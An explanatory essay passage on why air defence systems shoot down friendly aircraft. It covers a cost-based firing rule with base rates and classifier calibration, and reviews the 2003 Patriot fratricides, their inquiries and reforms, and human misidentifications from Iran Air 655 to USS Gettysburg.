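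The rule makes several simplifying assumptions. Every track is either hostile or harmless, and a hostile one always does its full damage unless the defence fires. The interceptor always hits, and firing it costs nothing. The crew must decide immediately and cannot wait for more information. Someone has already measured the harm from firing wrongly and the harm from wrongly holding fire on the same scale.

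A more realistic version allows for misses. Let *h* be the chance that the interceptor hits a hostile track and *f* the chance that it hits a friendly one. The rule becomes:

*p* > *fW* / (*fW* + *hL*)

If the interceptor is equally likely to hit a friendly aircraft or a hostile target, *f* and *h* cancel out and the threshold stays the same, however often the interceptor misses. But an airliner flying straight is easier to hit than a ballistic missile falling at great speed, which raises the threshold. If *f* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, and shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a hostile target through, the threshold is 64 per cent instead of 50. Other drawbacks of firing, such as using up an interceptor and the risk from falling debris, raise the threshold further, most of all when the interceptor seldom hits.

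The rule minimises total expected harm, so it allows some wrongful engagements. The US Department of Defense also accepts some. It tells its forces to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never firing.

### Adding the base rate

The probability *p* depends on the evidence about a track and on the base rate, meaning how common hostile tracks are among all tracks. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war, in which Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1.

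Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with evidence:

odds that the track is hostile = odds before the evidence × (chance of this evidence from a hostile track / chance of it from a friendly one)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours "hostile". The odds of "hostile" before the evidence are 1 to 4,000. If firing on a non-hostile target is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the system should fire only when the odds after the evidence are better than even, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 4,000. This threshold scales with how many times worse the first error is than the second.

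| Cost of a wrongful engagement compared with a leaker | Probability needed to fire | Likelihood ratio needed at 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% | 40 |
| Equal | 50% | 4,000 |
| 10 times | 91% | 40,000 |
| 100 times | 99% | 400,000 |

Suppose that hostile tracks never answer IFF and that an illustrative 5 per cent of friendly ones fail to answer. A hostile track is then 20 times as likely as a friendly one not to reply. Among 4,000 friendly tracks and one hostile one, however, 200 friendly tracks would fail to reply, so a silent track would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of being hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion without such a calculation. It wrote that when the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly and a missing IFF reply is unlikely to justify firing.

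Patriot's points can work on the same principle. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if the point values match real frequencies and the signs are independent. Using separate sets of points for peace and war then roughly accounts for differences in base rates and in the consequences of errors.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is an average over a 30-day campaign, and it counts flights rather than tracks on one battery's screen. The ratio is much lower after a reliable warning of an incoming missile. If one missile and ten friendly aircraft are in the sector, it is 10 to 1, and evidence that was far too weak an hour earlier may be enough to justify firing. This is a good reason to tie automatic mode to specific warnings and to switch it off when they expire.

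Even when the evidence for each judgement is very strong, a system that makes enough judgements will make some errors. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. For illustration, if there were two million observations and one in a million led to a wrongful engagement, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be two. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent.

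Such a system would still pass the test for equal costs. If it fired at all nine missiles and at two friendly aircraft, 82 per cent of its targets would be hostile, well above the required 50. If a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a leaker, it fails, because the required figure is 91 per cent. (The match with the two aircraft that Patriot really shot down comes from the choice of round numbers, and is no evidence of its true error rate.)

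An error rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. If a run of independent tests produces no errors, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at about three divided by the number of tests. Engineers would therefore need about three million tests without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

### Disputed costs, linked errors and imitation

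People disagree about how to weigh the harms in the rule. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. But some analysts compare the 35 with at least 20,000 enemy dead, which makes the rate well under 1 per cent. *Avoiding Fratricide* argues that the share of a force's own casualties is the better measure in a war where national survival is not at stake. It also argues that a death from friendly fire damages morale more than a similar loss to enemy fire, and can make soldiers too cautious to fight well. That raises *W*, though nobody can say by how much. People can also disagree about what to call friendly fire. After a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, the military blamed "incorrect targeting", but according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026), the Pentagon would not call it friendly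 fire.

Making *W* very large does not solve the problem. The same chapter includes a curve in which total losses fall as a force adds safeguards against fratricide, then rise again as the safeguards let more enemies through. Commanders kept Patriot on weapons hold against aircraft throughout the 1991 war. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, ground-based defences shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into Army air defence areas. The Office also said that Patriot contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft. This trade-off was reasonable when coalition fighters controlled the sky, but it might have been ruinous against an enemy with a strong air force.

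The calculation is also wrong if the signs of hostility share a cause. For example, hostile aircraft might always show three signs: no IFF reply, no answer on the radio and a course outside the safe corridor. Each sign might also appear in one friendly aircraft in 20. If the signs are independent, only one friendly aircraft in 8,000 shows all three, so the likelihood ratio is 8,000, which passes the test of 4,000 to 1. But a single electrical fault could silence the IFF set and the radio, and lead the pilot to take the shortest way home. If the three signs always occur together in friendly aircraft, the likelihood ratio is only 20.

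Errors can also come in clusters. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech news report drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three. This was apparently a person's mistake rather than an automatic system's, but it shows that wrongful engagements may not be independent of one another. Software that misjudges one aircraft in a formation will probably misjudge the others in the same way. An average of two errors per war could mean two in most wars, or none in nine wars and 20 in the tenth. A limit on shots is most useful against such clusters.

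An enemy can also deliberately give misleading evidence. An enemy pilot who follows a safe corridor at an ordinary speed shows the same signs of friendliness as a friendly one. Radar software that recognises aircraft relies on a few defining features, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy who learned what these features were could hide or alter them. Designers therefore have to keep the software secret, even from some allies, which makes it harder for those allies to check whether it would recognise their own aircraft. If defenders respond to imitation by giving less weight to signs of friendliness, friendly aircraft lose some of their protection.

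### When a confidence score is not a probability

In newer systems, part of the evidence may be a confidence score from a trained classifier. The cost rule requires a probability, and a score of 0.95 is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the tracks it scores at 0.95 for "drone" are drones. Engineers can check this by taking tracks whose identity they know, grouping them by score and counting the drones in each group. High scores are the hardest to check because errors are rare. A calibrated classifier is wrong about roughly one in a thousand tracks scored at 0.999, so engineers need several thousand such tracks to measure the error rate with any confidence.

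A classifier that passes this check can still give misleading scores if the base rate changes. Suppose that half the tracks in the training data were drones. A calibrated score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "drone". If the unit deploys the classifier where only one track in 4,001 is a drone, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 4,000, or a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A commander who set the engagement threshold at 0.95, expecting at most one mistake in 20 shots, would get about 200 mistakes for every correct shot among tracks with that score.

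Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate. Conditions missing from the training data are much harder to correct for. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck. The score reflects how well the image fits what the model learned, so it can be high even when no enemy truck is there. In fog, the model might classify every vehicle as a truck, or the enemy might have put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it.

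Raising the required score helps with ordinary borderline cases, but not with these. If every vehicle scores 0.99 in fog, a threshold of 0.98 excludes none of them. Devitt suggests combining several kinds of sensor with Bayesian methods, as self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and laser ranging. She adds that this works only if the sources are independent, and that a clever enemy can plant false evidence in several of them at once.

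### Why saturation pulls both ways

The basic cost rule assumes that a crew must decide immediately. On a quiet day, it can often hold fire, look again and still shoot in time. If *q* is the chance that a hostile track can still be stopped after a second look, waiting costs only (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the threshold becomes:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + (1 − *q*) × *L*)

If firing on a friendly track and letting a hostile one through are equally bad, and the chance of stopping the track later (*q*) is 90 per cent, the system should fire now only if the probability that the track is hostile (*p*) is above 91 per cent. In a saturation attack there may be no second chance, in which case *q* is zero and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. A larger share of tracks are also hostile in such an attack.

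Saturation also makes the evidence worse. Aircraft that fly close together can merge into one track on a surveillance radar, and operators may no longer know which of them took off from an enemy airfield. Patriot batteries relied on higher headquarters to confirm that an aircraft was hostile, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that a large battle could overload the data links and delay that confirmation. According to the Army's 1987 manual, a Patriot battalion's computer discarded tracks when it had too many to store, starting with remote tracks, then distant friends and low-threat hostiles. If the radar later picked up a discarded friend, the system might have had to identify it again during the raid.

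The airspace over Kuwait was in a similar state when the three F-15Es went down. Aktuálně.cz describes it as crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre, and investigators were looking at whether the mass of radar and jamming signals had disrupted communications.

If a zone contains 50 hostile drones and ten friendly aircraft, a track picked at random has an 83 per cent chance of being hostile. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is considered only as bad as letting a drone through, the cost rule allows the system to fire at every track, including all ten friendly aircraft, without further evidence. If it is considered 100 times as bad, the evidence must favour "hostile" by more than 20 to 1, which may be more than the overloaded sensors can provide.

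It is better to move friendly aircraft out of the zone before the raid arrives, since this puts fewer of them at risk without requiring better sensors. This is not always possible, because fighters may be needed in the same airspace to shoot down the drones. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights.

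### Writing the limits down in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders set the limits in an *advance control directive*. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also specify what records the system must keep.

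To prepare a directive, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the system through many scenarios, slow its decisions down to a speed people can follow, and adjust the limits based on what it did. The commander would sign the directive before the operation and take responsibility for it. More senior commanders would need to understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. Aegis crews already do part of this when they write and test doctrine statements before a deployment.

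Devitt herself raises a serious objection. There is considerable evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not foresee. War is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy has an incentive to create situations that the directive does not cover. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions whose results they can foresee, and that the machine will not depart from what they authorised.

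Applying the limits automatically is also a weakness, because the weapon will apply them even to a case that nobody had in mind, whereas a doctor who sees that a directive does not fit can stop and ask the family. A firing directive would be more useful if it also recorded the assumptions behind its limits. For example, it might assume that no more than 20 friendly flights a day cross the zone and that 95 per cent of them answer IFF. A crew that counts 200 flights, or sees replies failing, then has a clear reason to switch the mode off before anything goes wrong. Department of Defense policy supports this approach, since it requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for further testing.

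Recorded assumptions help less when a single friendly aircraft happens to look like a missile. Traffic and IFF replies could both be normal, and the crew would have no reason to doubt the settings until the system had selected the aircraft as a target.

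## How did Patriot batteries come to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of automatic fire going wrong. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they believed the computer's incorrect classification of the aircraft.

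Patriot otherwise did well in this war. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries did not engage six others because of where they were going to land. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with about 60 Patriot fire units, roughly 40 of them American.

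Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, gives 25 per cent, or three incidents in 12 engagements. That count includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at, so 18 per cent is the better figure for wrongful engagements. The rate per friendly flight was two in 41,000.

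Patriot had no general air defence role in this war. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Iraqi aircraft never took off. "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" asked Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The computer had misclassified the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile.

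### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

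The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence, so they launched.

The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified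 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board says they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the track was on the screen and the final part of it, but neither source gives the basis for its figure.

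The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted mode, Mode 4, had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the set answered any challenge during the mission. The battery could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole set would have disabled Mode 1 too.

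The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, a term that here refers to a battery cut off from its headquarters, not to automatic mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

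Some press reports blur the two meanings of "autonomous". The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", causing the wrong classification. The board attributed the classification to the computer's criteria and said the missing links left the crew with less information to question it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", and interprets this as advice not to put systems on automatic. The phrase may well have meant isolated units, since much of the briefing is about poor communications.

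### The F-16

On 24 March, a day after a Patriot battery had mistaken a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. AP reported that the missile damaged the radar and caused no American casualties.

It is doubtful that the battery was about to shoot. The Los Angeles Times describes the lock as preparation for firing, but pilots reported many locks that were not followed by a launch. An article on the military news site Trench Art cites Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, in which he wrote that many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile system. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released metal strips to confuse it, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to get the battery to break off. The Air Force said that the F-16 pilot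 had not known the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot was less apologetic, noting that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

Government Executive reports that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and that the battery misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to correct the mistake. The article gives no source for this, and the Defense Science Board's public summary says only that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

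### The F/A-18, step by step

The order to keep launchers on standby, which commanders gave after the Tornado shootdown to get a second look at each track, contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley's account of what happened on 2 April can be combined with press reports of the CENTCOM investigation:

1. Batteries had their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire. Their computers remained in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
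2. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which entered it as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile. Its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the troops they were defending.
4. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the battery to be prepared, and had not yet decided to fire.
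5. The battery brought its launchers to ready. The track already met the computer's conditions, so the first available launcher fired automatically.
6. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile. There was no ballistic missile, but there was an F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The sources differ on what was ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's summary more closely. It reports that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors then launched, and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted wording is closer to Hawley's version,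 in which the tactical director ordered a change of status and the computer then launched the missiles.

The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. According to the Post, the summary says that operators mistook the jet for a missile but does not explain why. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. *Machine Failing* describes a mechanism that could reconcile the two. When Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. MIT Technology Review reports a similar theory from Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991. A post-war report described by the Arms Control Association said only that interference could have contributed.

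### Why the standby order failed

Commanders got a second look, but it wrongly confirmed that a missile was coming. Two batteries and a command centre all agreed, and the CENTCOM summary says that each report made the others "increasingly confident". If interference between the radars had caused the false track, the second report largely repeated the same error. Asking another battery would then have been a poor check, although it would have been a good one for a fault in a single radar.

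Holding the launchers on standby had a separate weakness. Crews normally bring a launcher to ready as a preparation, which they can do early without committing to fire. Once standby was the only thing preventing automatic fire, bringing a launcher to ready also gave the computer permission to launch. An officer who was unsure about a track had a good reason to order the launchers to ready while he kept checking, since a real missile would arrive within minutes, but that order now caused the system to fire.

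The risk was also hard to see from the command centre. The tactical director controlled the order to the launchers, but the mode was set at the batteries below him. Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An order such as "ready, but do not engage" could have prevented the shootdown only if the battery also had a quick way to make the computer hold fire.

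In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls standby a poor solution and says the Army later replaced it with a control called Weapon Safe. This control keeps launchers ready to fire but requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Semi-automatic mode had always included a separate decision to fire, but with less help from the computer. In 2003, commanders were trying to keep the computer's help while taking back the decision to fire, but their equipment had no proper control for this.

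### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Army briefing described by Government Executive gives one reason for the failures: in earlier tests and exercises, so many systems had challenged aircraft at once that the aircraft's transponders jammed. Adding batteries to an area could therefore make friendly aircraft harder to identify.

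Better IFF would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It is less clear that better IFF would have saved White's F/A-18, because the computer had classified a false track as a missile, and a false track has no transponder to answer a challenge. White's own transponder could have been working without changing that classification.

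The Defense Science Board also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links and software to routinely share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did so. This fits the Tornado's case well. In the F/A-18's case, the batteries and their headquarters were in contact, which spread the mistake. They lacked a report from another kind of sensor, or from somebody who knew where the Navy's jets were.

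The board's third criticism, that Patriot's design suited a much heavier missile attack than the one it faced in this war, also applied to the crews' training. According to the Army briefing, the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the branch had got into this position. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They found that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the Army did not build the warnings into training or procedures. Crews went to war believing the system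 would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had even found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

Hawley's team called the design problem "undisciplined automation". Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. The Army had also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them mostly in set drills. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

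*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end, when major changes are expensive. The article argues that even experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much, because poor identification left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It therefore argues that the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control addresses the problem too late.

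The article is too pessimistic about the Tornado. If the British board is right that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft after a delay, a crew who knew the label was unreliable might have waited those extra seconds, although a real anti-radiation missile could have hit them first. The article is more convincing about the origins of the problem. The crew should not have needed to guess that a friendly jet on its way to land could meet the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, because testers already knew it could make that mistake.

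The article's evidence that a different way of developing software would have prevented the accidents is weaker. Its example of success is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose program scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run's engineers could patch the program as problems appeared during the operation, but a later software update cannot undo a wrongful Patriot engagement.

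### The dispute over blame

Nobody faced discipline for shooting down the Tornado. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

The F/A-18 shootdown was more contentious. Hawley writes that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a mistake as avoidable once its result is known. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system. In December 2004, a CENTCOM spokeswoman told The Washington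 Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

The available timing supports Hawley. White's father said Navy officials had told him that White radioed that he could see two missiles launching and tried to evade them, and that they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds. In roughly that time, the tactical director would have had to realise that the battery had fired without his intending it, decide that a track confirmed by two batteries was false, and get an abort order to the right people. His earlier order is easier to criticise, because the investigation found that soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing a battery to launch status. But whoever approved the procedure also bears responsibility, because it allowed an order to get ready to result in firing if somebody overlooked a setting.

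White's father, a former Air Force combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. He called his son's death a heartbreak but told the Post he did not hold the young soldiers personally responsible.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force's immediate response was to withdraw the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles either, so the most important question about the restrictions, whether a battery could get permission in time to stop a real missile, went untested.

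In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Procedures already existed for flying home with a broken IFF set, but the Tornado's crew could not follow them without knowing that theirs was broken.

In the longer term, the US Army changed both equipment and training. Besides Weapon Safe, it tried out a fire coordination centre at the battalion's command post, modelled loosely on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, so that two people in a battery's control van would no longer have to decide by themselves whether to fire. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army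 accepting that the system is not always right.

Hawley was less impressed by the training reforms. His team worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, and it got good results. Units bought more training equipment afterwards, but the Army did little to reorganise its courses around the method and kept moving soldiers between jobs before they could become expert. In 2017 he wrote that the length of training had still not increased substantially.

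Later tests support him. After training that ran into the summer of 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software and the fire coordination centre, and fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley has an interest here because his team had recommended many of the reforms. But J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, similarly concluded from a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that fratricides still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Because these tests are meant to expose weaknesses, they cannot predict the error rate in a war, but they show that the reforms had not removed the problem.

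Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down the first F-16 Ukraine lost, in August 2024. Even if correct, the reports do not establish whether an operator authorised the shot or the computer fired in automatic mode. They would also be weak evidence about the American reforms, because Ukraine trains and commands its own crews.

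## Do people misidentify targets less often than automatic modes?

Nobody knows whether people misidentify targets less often than automatic modes, because armed forces do not publish error rates for either relative to the number of aircraft at risk. People have shot down airliners and friendly fighters after considering the evidence, sometimes for several minutes.

Two well-known cases belong among the human errors, though they are often counted against automatic modes. The crew of USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, had an automatic mode available but decided to fire themselves. Early reports blamed ground-based air defences for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but later reports point to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

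### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's sensors had tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's recorded data, available to the Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and answering IFF challenges with a civilian code. But sailors in the combat information centre told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

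The mistake probably began with an IFF reading. One operator reported a military code, and investigators thought his equipment was still set to the area around the airport, where it had picked up a military aircraft. The crew also knew that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive. Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment".

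Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He turned the firing key himself. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody on the ship had been negligent, but it recommended better displays because the large screens did not show the aircraft's height. Sailors had to read it from changing numbers on a small screen.

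Some later analysts have suggested that the computers also contributed by reusing a track number. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a number. When the system merged the two tracks, it kept the Sides's number and reassigned the Vincennes's number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

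The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the airliner to be no threat. People on ships a few miles apart therefore made both correct and incorrect judgements about the same aircraft within a few minutes.

### Two airliners caught in air defence alerts

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for a counter-attack. A few hours later, an operator of a Tor-M1 short-range missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

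According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the Tor unit and then failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the track, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without permission about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and fired again half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guards commander had earlier said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Those ten seconds may be only the last part of the 45.

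Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, had a forensic team review the evidence in 2021. The team found no sign that Iran had planned the shootdown, but thought the Iranian account left too much unexplained and blamed the authorities for leaving the airspace open. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning and no one fired at them, so the false bearing alone was not enough to cause a shootdown.

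Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 is harder to classify. On 25 December 2024, the Embraer jet was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack when something damaged it from outside. The crew flew across the Caspian Sea, but the plane crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February 2025, described damage from foreign metal objects but did not name a weapon. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles fired in response to Ukrainian drones had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft.

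If the missiles were meant for drones and exploded near the jet, nobody misidentified the jet; it was a bystander. In 2025 the Azerbaijani news site Minval published a statement that it attributed to the commander of the Russian missile crew. According to the statement, his superiors ordered him by telephone to fire, although fog prevented him from seeing the target. Russia has not confirmed this. The public evidence does not establish what the crew's radar showed or how long they had, so we can say only that a person probably chose the target.

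### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case occurred in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

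The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. They expected missiles because the Houthis had been attacking the strike group, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how poor their picture of the airspace was. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks, and the cruiser's IFF equipment kept failing. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so the lack of a friendly reply seemed like stronger evidence of a threat than it was.

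Neither account gives the time the captain had to decide, but they show how slowly the strike group reacted to evidence of a mistake. The group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. The investigators also blamed actions at several other levels. The Gettysburg had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen.

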